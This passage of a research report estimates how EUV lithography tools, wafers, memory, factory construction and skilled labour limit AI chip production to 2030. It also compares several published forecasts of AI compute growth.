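The number of N3 wafers per gigawatt has the largest effect on the result, and Patel's figure of 55,000 looks high. At SemiAnalysis's low ratio of about six Rubin processors per wafer, 55,000 wafers make 330,000 processors, which allows a plausible 3 kilowatts for each. If a wafer instead yielded 18 processors, half of what fits on it by Dean's figures, the same 330,000 would need only about 18,000 wafers. The total would then reach 55,000 only if the accompanying server processors and network chips used twice as much N3 silicon as the Rubins. If the true total were 35,000 wafers, a gigawatt would need 1.6 million passes and the ceiling would rise from 215 to about 270 gigawatts.

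TSMC's output can be used as a rough check on Patel's figure of 20 gigawatts for America. *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reported in June that the company had reached up to 175,000 N3 wafers a month, or 2.1 million a year. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for 38 gigawatts, of which AI's share, just under 60%, would be about 23. This is close to Patel's figure, though many of the chips installed in 2026 were Blackwells made on N5.

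Patel deliberately ignored improvements in the tools. ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 watts towards 1,000, which shortens each exposure, and it sells upgrades for tools already in factories. Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 25% of ASML's sales. If the average tool became 5% faster each year, the 2030 ceiling would rise by 22%, to about 260 gigawatts.

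Newer processes use up some of that gain because they need more EUV passes. Patel estimates that lithography's share of the cost of an advanced logic wafer has risen from 17% around 2014 to about 30% now. The latest DRAM generations also use more EUV layers, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July earnings call. Stacking DRAM cells in three dimensions would reverse this trend by storing far more bits per pass, but Patel doesn't expect it until the end of the decade or soon after.

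High-NA tools, whose wider-angled optics print finer features, could also save passes, because one exposure can replace several on a standard tool. ASML's figure of 65 does not include these tools, and their contribution is still small. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was using them in volume production, but only for certain layers of some PC processors.

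The ceiling also counts tools that will arrive too late in 2030 to print anything that year. ASML assembles each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Counting only the 645 or so tools in place at the end of 2029 lowers the ceiling to about 185 gigawatts. Faster tools would raise it by roughly as much, so 200 gigawatts remains a fair central figure if Patel's wafer count is right.

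### What the ceiling allows AI to do

AI will not get every EUV tool, since phones, PCs and ordinary servers need them too. The table below shows what different shares of the 755 tools would allow, starting from Patel's 20 gigawatts in 2026. Because EUV tools limit silicon area, the last column multiplies the growth in gigawatts by romeo's growth factor of 1.35 a year for FLOP/s per mm².

| AI's share of EUV capacity in 2030 | New chips, gigawatts a year | Growth per year in gigawatts | Growth per year in compute |
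|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54 | 1.28 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 108 | 1.52 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 162 | 1.69 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 215 | 1.81 | 2.4 |

AI probably uses about a quarter of EUV capacity. At Rubin's rate, making 20 gigawatts of AI chips takes 40 million EUV passes, and 275 tools can do about 163 million a year. If AI's share stayed the same, the compute added each year could grow by a factor of 1.7 a year. It has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and continuing at that rate until 2030 would require all the world's EUV capacity and some gains from faster tools. The estimate of AI's current share leaves out chips installed outside America, so the real room for growth is somewhat smaller.

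The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates before 2030, provided investment continues. This is consistent with the numbers above if the developers of those models keep taking a larger share of AI chips. It seems less likely that every developer could keep up the pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, about a quarter of the ceiling. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space. Together these figures come to 256 gigawatts a year, more than all 755 tools could supply.

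### Going back to older processes

A shortage of EUV tools might push designers back to 7nm chips, which factories can print with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools. ASML is making around 130 advanced DUV tools in 2026, about twice its number of EUV tools, and plans to make 30% more in 2027. Patel's interviewer suggested that a modern 7nm chip might not be much worse than Blackwell, because Nvidia's chips improved only about threefold in 16-bit arithmetic between the 7nm A100 and Blackwell, partly through better design.

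Patel replied that slower arithmetic is only part of the loss. Large models run on many chips at once, 160 in one deployment by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and a tenth of that between racks. A coarser process fits less on each chip, so more data has to cross the slower links between chips. At 100 tokens a second, Blackwell runs some open models about 20 times as efficiently as the previous generation, though its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

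That example is weaker than it sounds because both generations use versions of N5. The difference between them comes from connections and design, and a new 7nm chip could copy some of it. Patel accepts this, and agrees that companies might fall back on 7nm if compute became valuable enough to justify the extra power and cost.

China depends on that reserve now because export controls keep it from buying EUV tools. Patel expects that by 2030 China will make DUV tools without foreign parts, perhaps 100 a year, and will have working EUV tools but not yet be able to produce them in volume. ASML took five to seven years to go from working EUV tools to mass production.

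### Why new factories come slowly

EUV tools have to be used in a clean room, where the ventilation replaces all the air every three seconds because a few particles can ruin a wafer. Patel says a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built a data centre in eight months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years for a chip factory, which probably includes installing the tools and starting production.

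TSMC's site in Arizona has gone more slowly than that. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company announced the site in 2020 and that the first factory, after five years of construction, was still increasing production in July 2026. Tools were scheduled to move into the second factory in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth in December 2026. Later factories should go faster because local contractors and staff now have experience, but a factory started at the end of 2026 is unlikely to make many chips before 2029.

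Once the tools are in place, the manufacturer has to tune them until enough of the dies work. Successive layers must line up to within about three nanometres, with dozens of other steps between one EUV pass and the next. A new line that yields half as many good dies as a mature one needs twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. Musk has proposed a factory making a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but could not develop the manufacturing process quickly. Intel and Samsung have decades of experience and still struggle to match TSMC.

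Insiders disagree about whether buildings or machines limit chip production more. In March, Patel said clean rooms would be the main obstacle in 2026 and 2027, and EUV tools by 2028 or 2029. In December, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, blamed the tools. TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) reports that Wei told customers at the Arizona ceremony, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you", and then pointed out the heads of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research as the people to pressure instead.

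ASML's own admission that it will not meet demand in 2027 supports the point, although Wei was joking and TSMC benefits when customers complain to someone else. The limit probably differs from place to place, with clean-room space holding back memory makers and late tools holding back TSMC's newest lines. Other kinds of tools besides EUV are also in short supply. EUV accounts for about 28% of the cost of an N3 wafer, and a line can't produce anything without deposition and etching machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research.

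*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, builds this slowness into its equations. It assumes that producers can expand the stock of computing equipment over about two years at normal cost, and that expanding faster adds a cost that rises with the fourth power of the pace, compared with the square for ordinary equipment. Doubling the pace therefore multiplies the extra cost by 16 instead of four. The exponent is an assumption, with a range of three to five, but a steep curve fits what happened in 2026, when memory prices multiplied while output barely changed.

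### TSMC's plans

TSMC is expanding quickly by its own standards. It plans to increase the combined capacity of N2 and A16 by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, or 2.9-fold in two years, and CoWoS capacity by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in five years. It estimates 11-fold growth in demand for AI wafers between 2022 and 2026, an average of about 80% a year.

The 70% figure is compatible with a shortage of tools because N2 is new and started from a small base, and chipmakers can reuse some EUV tools from older lines. A chipmaker that moves tools to a new process gets denser chips but loses output on the old one. Total output of advanced wafers should therefore grow at a rate much closer to the 25% a year at which the world's stock of EUV tools is growing. CoWoS needs no EUV, which is a large part of why TSMC could expand it so much faster and why it stopped being the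 only bottleneck.

Using every EUV tool for AI would require far more factory space than TSMC has. At Patel's rates, producing 215 gigawatts of AI chips a year would take nearly a million N3 wafers a month, 5.6 times the June 2026 output. TSMC and its rivals would have to expand N3 and its successors by about 54% a year for four years while giving up nearly all other production.

Wei's statements show how quickly supply tightened. In June, Wei called supply "a little bit tight", described the year's growth in demand as "insane" and said TSMC was speeding up its expansion to avoid becoming the bottleneck (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six months later, TSMC had no wafers to spare. Patel's interviewer, citing SemiAnalysis, put TSMC's total capital spending over the previous three years at about $100 billion. Nvidia, which owns no factories, earned around $40 billion in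 one quarter.

### Memory makers' plans

Memory makers are expanding from a worse starting point, because they built almost no new factories for three or four years. Patel explains that prices were low and the companies lost money in 2023, so they had little reason to build. Prices took about a year to respond to AI's growing need for memory, and the companies took another three to six months to start new factories. The factories take two years to build, so Patel expects little new clean-room space until late 2027 or 2028.

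Until the new factories open, the memory companies are adding capacity in existing ones. Micron bought a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are fitting more capacity into their existing sites. Their equipment orders have already jumped. According to StatementDog's transcript, ASML's memory business is growing by 75%. ASML attributes this to added capacity for HBM and ordinary DRAM, and to the extra EUV layers in new generations of memory. The new machines should raise output well before the new factories open, because each newer generation gets more bits from a wafer.

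Memory could limit AI even if logic did not. Each gigawatt takes 170,000 DRAM wafers, so 215 gigawatts a year would take about 3 million wafers a month. Patel thinks each of the three memory makers may reach a million a month, so all three would have to work almost entirely for AI. Chipmakers also cannot quickly switch a factory between logic and memory, because the two need different mixes of tools. Even moving a DRAM line to the next generation means replacing much of its equipment.

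Governments have considered intervening in the memory market. The industry association SEMI warned the Trump administration that intervening in memory prices or capacity could worsen the shortage (Wang 2026, *SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market*). SEMI represents companies that profit from high prices, but its argument has some merit because low prices stopped memory makers from building in 2023.

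### Why suppliers are cautious

A chipmaker loses sales if it builds too little, but has to keep paying for an idle factory if it builds too much, as memory makers did only three years ago. Patel says many suppliers still don't believe demand will be as large as AI developers describe, and that they keep calling SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the following year too high even after earlier ones proved correct.

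According to Patel, AI developers know what they need, but Nvidia cautiously builds a little less than that, and each supplier further down the chain cuts the number again. If a developer wants 100 units of new capacity and each of four successive suppliers plans for 90% of what its customer orders, the last one prepares for 66. The last supplier in the chain often has the longest lead time.

Patel reports that the same worry makes TSMC prefer to give wafers to server processors rather than AI chips, because it sees demand for processors as steadier. Customers can overcome this by taking on the risk themselves. Nvidia obtained most of its N3 supply by placing orders it could not cancel, and possibly by paying deposits, well before Google and Amazon asked for more. By early 2026, Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year agreements with memory makers.

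The caution is fading at ASML, whose customers now want to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030. Advance orders are better evidence of future supply than suppliers' speeches, especially if customers can't cancel them. But if demand falls, they only move the loss from the toolmaker to the chipmaker or its customers.

### Skilled workers

Companies can't hire experienced staff quickly, even with plenty of money. TSMC's Arizona project alone will create more than 40,000 construction jobs over the years of building and employ over 18,000 people on site, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). The narrowest shortages are in much smaller groups, such as the people who work on EUV optics at Zeiss. Patel guesses that there are fewer than a thousand of them, all highly specialised.

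Labour can limit how fast chip output grows. If output is to grow 30% a year and each worker becomes 5% more productive each year, the workforce has to grow by 24% a year, which doubles it in a little over three years. Half the staff would then have joined during that time, even if nobody had left. Chip workers learn by solving problems on a running line, so having this many new staff could lower productivity instead of raising it by the assumed 5%.

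*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) estimated that larger chip orders would take longer to fill. An order for around 100,000 chips would take months to years, while Nvidia obtained capacity from TSMC. An order for 10 million would take three to five years, while TSMC built factories. An order for a billion would have to wait for the world to train more engineers and technicians and to build more of everything from power plants to toolmakers' own tools. The estimate for 10 million was too pessimistic. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, mostly by taking a larger share of existing factories' capacity and fitting more compute on each chip. There is much less room to do this for the next tenfold increase.

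The most specific claim about labour comes from *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025). The paper concludes that shortages of skilled workers make it unlikely that expanding factories alone would bring cumulative compute capacity above 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034. It argues that this makes some early scenarios for transformative AI less likely but still leaves room for a large expansion.

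That limit is extremely high. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit rate for a year performs about 3 × 10²² operations, so performing 10³⁶ in a year would take about 30 trillion H100s. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The EUV ceiling of 215 gigawatts a year corresponds to about 430 million H100-equivalents, if a gigawatt holds 330,000 Rubins and each matches six H100s. If factories made that many every year for ten years and, generously, every chip ran for all ten, the chips would perform about 1.4 × 10³³ operations. Even with chips ten times as good as Rubin, the total would be only about one-seventieth of 10³⁶.

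Negele and colleagues' conclusion is therefore almost certainly right, but it has little bearing on the 2020s, when machines and buildings impose a much lower limit. Labour matters sooner because worker shortages are one reason those machines and buildings are slow to arrive. If Zeiss cannot train enough people to polish and coat mirrors, the statistics will show this as a shortage of EUV tools.

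### Could AI speed up chip manufacturing?

Advanced AI might relieve these shortages by doing some of the specialists' work. It could find the causes of defects, schedule tools better and diagnose breakdowns, so that the same factories produce more chips. These one-time gains would be valuable but limited, because neither uptime nor yield can exceed 100%. Raising an EUV tool's uptime from 90 to 95% gives 6% more passes. Raising the yield of a large die from 70 to 90% gives 29% more chips, and raising it to 100% would give 43% more.

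The LessWrong post *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would raise the growth rate of chip output by only 20 to 30%. For chips below 7nm, annual growth would rise from 14% to between 16.8 and 18.2%. Over ten years, output would multiply by 4.7 to 5.3 instead of 3.7. The author has spent more than three years putting AI into chip factories and is 70 to 80% confident about which bottlenecks it could address, but calls the growth estimate a guess.

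The baseline is already out of date. ASML's plans imply growth of about 25% a year in the stock of EUV tools, so high prices and large orders have persuaded human managers to expand faster than the post expected AGI to. This suggests that a good part of the slow growth came from caution, though it doesn't refute the argument that physical steps take time. AI could reduce that caution just by earning enough to make suppliers confident.

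The remaining disagreement is about physical work. An AI that plans perfectly still has to wait for concrete to set, mirrors to cool and engineers to rebuild a tool the size of a bus. If planning and troubleshooting take 40% of the time needed to open a factory and AI halves that part, a four-year project still takes more than three years. Capable robots or a simpler way of printing chips would change this calculation. Companies are working on particle accelerators as light sources, but Patel thinks anything simple and easy to scale is very unlikely to replace EUV by 2030.

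AI has a better chance of shortening the path from a finished chip design to mass production. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* examines that path for existing processes, because its speed affects how much today's compute can help create future compute. Getting a better chip into production six months earlier yields more compute per wafer sooner, but the number of wafers stays the same, so even a much faster design cycle would not raise the EUV ceiling.

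## Supply-side forecasts of AI compute to 2030

The EUV ceiling is the most compute that chipmakers could deliver to AI, and several groups have forecast how much they will deliver. The oldest forecast dates from August 2024 and the next from April 2025, so they can now be checked against two years of chip sales.

### How much AI compute exists

Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales are the best figures to compare forecasts against. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) estimated that more than 15 million H100-equivalents had been sold so far. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated about 20 million by the end of 2025. The January count probably stopped at the third quarter of 2025, for which the later estimate is about 16 million.

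Total capacity tripled during 2025, and sales were 2.7 times those of 2024. These figures imply sales of about 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 13 million in 2025. Growth in 2026 has been slightly slower. Epoch AI found in October that the capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months, and in November that total capacity was 2.6 times that of a year earlier. At those rates, the total will be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

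Growth rates depend heavily on the starting year. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3 times a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, while the total for all large chip designers has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush for H100s after ChatGPT. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies compute by 64 and the higher rate by 391, so the choice of period can change a forecast for 2030 sixfold.

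It isn't clear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some sign of a slowdown in the quarterly data, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July. Meanwhile, Google's partner Broadcom doubled its TPU shipments in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of them a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a forecast that misses by 20% is within the margin of error. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference while most of the stock is less than two years old.

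### Epoch AI's chip count of 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as was used to train GPT-4.

Epoch AI based its estimate of chip supply on the output of leading-edge wafers, which it put at 100,000 to 330,000 a month, growing 5 to 20% a year. That adds up to 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. It assumed that about 20% of them would go to data-centre AI chips. Output of those chips would grow 30 to 100% a year, the range in which TSMC's packaging capacity had recently grown. Company forecasts fell inside that range. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year, which Epoch AI converted to 35% more chips a year after allowing for price rises. AMD's forecast of 70% a year implied about 60% more chips.

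Epoch AI then estimated how much of the world's stock of AI chips one training run could use. It assumed that a single developer would hold 10 to 40% of the chips, use about 80% of those for training, and train for two to nine months. The 80% appears to follow from the growth rate of training compute. If serving a model takes about as much compute as training it did, and training the next model takes four times as much, training gets 80%.

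The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents in one run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range was 20 to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The two median figures are consistent, since 100 million H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed would perform 9 × 10²⁹ operations in about 130 days.

The 100 million chips are for a single training run. If a developer with 20% of the world's chips could put 80% of them into that run, the median world supply would be about 625 million. The 100 million is easy to mistake for a world total, partly because Epoch AI used the same number for one elsewhere. That total was for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so the world would need about 100 million if one developer could get a fifth of production.

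Epoch AI's overall figure was only 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP because it expected electricity to run short before chips did. Forecasts by utilities and analysts suggested that US data centres could grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to other uses and 30 to AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives about 8 gigawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts.

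The assumptions have held up unevenly:

| Assumption in August 2024 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 million H100s shipped in 2024 | about 2.7 million, including H200s |
| CoWoS capacity grows 30 to 100% a year | about 87% in 2025 |
| Packaging and HBM limit output, while wafers don't | true in 2025, but N3 wafers were scarce by 2026 |
| Leading-edge wafer output grows 5 to 20% a year | probably faster, with EUV tools growing about 25% a year |
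| AI gets about 20% of leading-edge wafers | 10 to 12% in 2025, about a third in 2026 |
| 30 gigawatts for AI in the US by 2030 | about 20 at the start of 2026 |

The count of H100s comes from quarterly estimates by Epoch AI. The report correctly predicted what would limit chip production for the first year and a half, but underestimated H100 shipments and probably wafer output. Its assumed 20% share of wafers was too high for 2025 and too low for 2026. As an upper bound, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run could reach 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP if AI chips took all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nanometres and below.

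The power estimate, which set the headline figure, has proved the least accurate. The last row of the table combines a world total of about 30 gigawatts with Epoch AI's finding that 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States. If the United States added another 20 gigawatts in 2026, as Patel estimated, it passed the power estimate for 2030 about four years early. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast, but noted that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more. If that limit is relaxed, the chip estimate of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP is more useful, at least as a measure of what the hardware would allow.

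### The forecast published with AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within three years. The compute forecast behind it uses Dean's annual growth rates for chip efficiency (1.35 times) and chip production (1.65 times). At those rates, the world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.25 times a year and reaches 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. The estimates in the next table come from Epoch AI's figures, and the 2026 estimates assume that growth continued at its recent rate to the end of the year.

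| Millions of H100-equivalents | New, forecast | New, estimated | Stock, forecast | Stock, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 5 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 2025 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | about 30 | 40 | about 50 |
| 2027 | 60 | | 100 | |

That is very good for a forecast of something growing this fast, although a starting point that was too high helped a little. Dean thought that Nvidia made only 60% of the AI compute sold in 2023 and that Google accounted for most of the rest, several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later data put Google's chips at about 190,000 H100-equivalents that year. The real stock started lower than Dean estimated and grew faster, tripling in 2025 when Dean expected it to double.

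The extra growth came mostly from more silicon. Dean expected the average chip sold in 2025 to provide 1.22 times as much compute per mm² as an H100, rising to 1.64 times in 2026. Blackwell provides about 1.26 times as much, and because Rubin is arriving late, the 2026 average is probably not much higher. At that density, producing 30 million H100-equivalents takes the area of about 23 million H100s, compared with 16 million in the forecast.

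The wafer limit came sooner than Dean forecast because AI chip production used more silicon. Dean calculated that AI chips would need at most about 40% of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity by 2027, even if their output doubled every year, and that a shortage of wafers would slow growth in output to a factor of about 1.25 a year only after that. AI already used about a third of that capacity in 2026, and N3 was sold out. The forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 still looks likely to hold, because it now requires sales of about 50 million in 2027, less than twice those of 2026.

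In February 2026, AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which found that compute had grown mostly on pace, although AI progress overall was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. The exception was the size of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it stressed how little companies disclose. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outsider's record of 53 of the scenario's predictions, rates the increases in compute as mostly late. Epoch AI's sales data support the finding that the world's total stock of compute grew mostly on pace, but the tracker may be right about individual training runs.

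OpenAI's compute has also stayed close to Dean's projection for the leading company. Dean put the leading company's compute at 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, growing 3.4 times a year, which would give about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later.

### Extending the trends

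In a study of AI supercomputers, also from April 2025, Epoch AI researchers instead extrapolated from the largest single systems. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025) reports that the performance of these systems had grown 2.5 times a year since 2019. The number of chips and the performance of each chip had both grown 1.6 times a year, while cost and power had doubled every year. If these trends continued, the leading system would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts by June 2030.

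That works out at $100,000 and 4.5 kilowatts per chip, so each chip would be a far larger device than an H100. If performance grows 2.5-fold a year from that of xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in early 2025, the 2030 system would match more than 20 million H100s. The researchers thought a company could probably obtain the chips and the money, but 9 gigawatts was more than any existing industrial site uses. They suggested companies might spread the training over several sites.

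The largest sites have kept up with this trend so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a September 2026 finding that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. xAI planned to expand its Colossus 2 site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with about a million on the study's trend. Growth may then pause, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, with a return to trend by early 2028.

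In September 2025, Epoch AI published the broadest of these extrapolations, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind had commissioned. Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing fourfold to fivefold a year, so that the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times as much as those of 2025, while total installed capacity would grow only 2.3-fold a year. Training runs could grow faster than the total, Epoch AI argued, because a single run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity.

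That room would shrink quickly. Capacity growing 2.3-fold a year would increase 64-fold in five years. A run with 1,000 times the compute would then occupy 39% of the world's AI chips if it lasted as long as today's runs. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the run would need 121% of them, which is impossible. Training for two and a half times as long would cut the 39% to about 16%. But by 2030 the projection is close to the point where training compute can no longer grow faster than chip capacity, and it couldn't continue for many years after that.

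### Forecasts in which growth slows

The newest forecasts take these limits into account. *Compute Forecast* (2026), from Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's place in AI, builds on work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts of data-centre capacity, starting from about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the beginning of 2026. On this measure, growth has already slowed from 3.4 times a year to about 2.2, and it is forecast to fall to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV tools.

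The AI Futures Project had expected AI compute capacity to reach 435 gigawatts in 2030. That required capacity to grow 1.9 times a year after 2027, which is hard to reconcile with Dean's view that growth in chip output would slow to 1.25 times a year. The group has since cut its forecast to 300 gigawatts, according to an earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast. Europe 2031 used a logistic curve to extend the lower forecast by a year, which gave 373 gigawatts in 2031.

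As a check, Europe 2031 used Patel's method to estimate that all the world's EUV tools could make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. The forecast requires about 343 gigawatts of new chips, so AI would have to use an average of around 42% of EUV capacity over the six years. AI probably uses about a quarter now, so even this cautious forecast depends on AI's share rising further.

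The AI Futures Project also feeds a compute forecast into its main model, which estimates when AI will automate coding and then AI research. Slower compute growth delays those dates. At 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the group also factored in slower growth in training compute and research staff, the transition shifted to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

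The model is less informative about chips than about their consequences. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that its input data had not changed since December 2025, and one of the forecasters had since become more optimistic about AI investment. The model also leaves out any speed-up in chip production that AI might cause.

### The forecasts in common units

The table converts each forecast to H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, except where it shows another date. Most of the conversions are approximate. Dean's figure extends the forecast beyond 2027 with chip output growing by a factor of 1.25 a year and efficiency by a factor of 1.35. The range for the AI Futures Project depends on whether chips stay at Rubin's level of about 2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt or keep improving by 40% a year.

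| Forecast | Made | Method | Growth per year | Compute in 2030 | Limit expected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip count | August 2024 | Adds up wafers, packaging and HBM | 1.3 to 2 (number of chips) | 100 million in one run, about 625 million worldwide | Power, then packaging and HBM |
| Dean | April 2025 | Chip efficiency times chip area | 2.25 to 2027, then about 1.7 | about 660 million | Packaging and HBM, then wafers |
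| Epoch AI, supercomputers | April 2025 | Trend in the largest systems | 2.5 | over 20 million in one system (June) | Power |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | September 2025 | Trend in installed capacity | 2.3 | about 1.3 billion | None, if investment continues |
| AI Futures Project, revised | 2026 | Supply chain with slowing growth | 2.2 falling to 1.25 (gigawatts) | 550 to 900 million (300 gigawatts) | EUV tools |
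| Growth of 2026 continued | November 2026 | Simple extrapolation | 2.6 | about 2.4 billion | None considered |

EUV capacity limits which of these totals are feasible. Starting from about 30 million in 2026, sales would have to grow about 1.7 times a year to reach a stock of 600 million by 2030. AI's current quarter of EUV capacity could support this if chips keep improving. A stock of 1.3 billion requires growth of 2.2 times a year and more than half of EUV capacity. A stock of 2.4 billion requires about 2.65 times a year, more than all the world's EUV tools could support at their current speed. The current growth rate therefore can't last until 2030 on existing plans, while a stock of 600 million no longer looks ambitious.

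### Errors the forecasts share

The trend-based forecasts extend growth that came partly from AI's rising share of chip production. Sales of AI chips grew 2.5 times a year or more partly because AI took wafers, memory and packaging capacity that had gone to other products or stood idle. *AI in 2030* also assumes that each training run will use a rising share of AI chips. Neither source of growth can last indefinitely. Epoch AI's 2024 chip count made the opposite mistake by holding AI's share of wafers at about 20%, which was above its actual share in 2025 but well below its share in 2026. Dean recognized that the share would reach a limit but expected it to happen later than it did.

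Epoch AI also relied too much on suppliers' plans. It cited TSMC's plan to expand packaging by 60% a year and the company's forecast that AI demand would grow 50%. Dean cited the same plan but expected TSMC to beat it, and it did. TSMC now plans to have expanded packaging by more than 80% a year, and estimates that demand for AI wafers has grown at about the same rate since 2022. Utilities were just as cautious about power. Companies that have to pay for unused capacity tend to announce what they are confident of selling, so their plans are better treated as a minimum while demand is strong. The same plans would have been too high if demand had collapsed.

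The detailed forecasts have mostly been too low so far, while the simple extrapolations are probably too high for 2030. Several of the detailed forecasts agree on around 600 million, but they share sources, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Dean took the 1.35 for chip efficiency from Epoch AI. The AI Futures Project's revised figure builds on Dean's work, and Europe 2031 checked that figure against Patel's EUV estimate. If Patel's wafer count is too high, for example, the ceiling and Europe 2031's check are both wrong in the same direction.

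None of the forecasts allowed for a sharp rise in the price of memory. Dean expected the cost of an H100-equivalent, including the data centre and its running costs, to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027. The 60 million added in 2027 would then cost about $900 billion. If the cost stayed at the $20,000 forecast for 2026, they would cost $1.2 trillion, and chipmakers might be unable to sell all the chips Dean forecast even if they could make them.

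## Projections limited by spending and construction time

Dean's forecast could fail for lack of buyers even if chipmakers could meet it. Two arguments from 2025 center on this kind of limit. Nesov argued that developers would soon reach the most they could spend on one training system. Epoch AI argued that larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer to learn whether the previous one paid off.

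### From $4.5 billion to $770 billion

*Slowdown After 2028* compares the largest training systems at two-year intervals:

| Year | System | FLOP/s at 16 bits | Cost, everything included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells (Abilene) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
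| 2030 | projected | – | $770 billion |

Nesov rounds the increase in speed from 2022 to 2026 to 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Cost rose from about $4.5 billion to $25 billion in two years, or 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, cost grows about 5.5-fold every two years, reaching the $140 billion after two more years and the $770 billion after four.

Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible but thinks $770 billion probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then. If spending stops rising after 2028, growth falls to the 1.4 times a year of price-performance. The 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as fast as GPT-4's, since 3.55⁶ is about 2,000. Repeating that gain at the slower rate takes:

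years = ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6

That is around 2050. It would take 29 years at 1.3 times a year or 19 years at 1.5 times a year, the ends of the range that the price-performance record supports.

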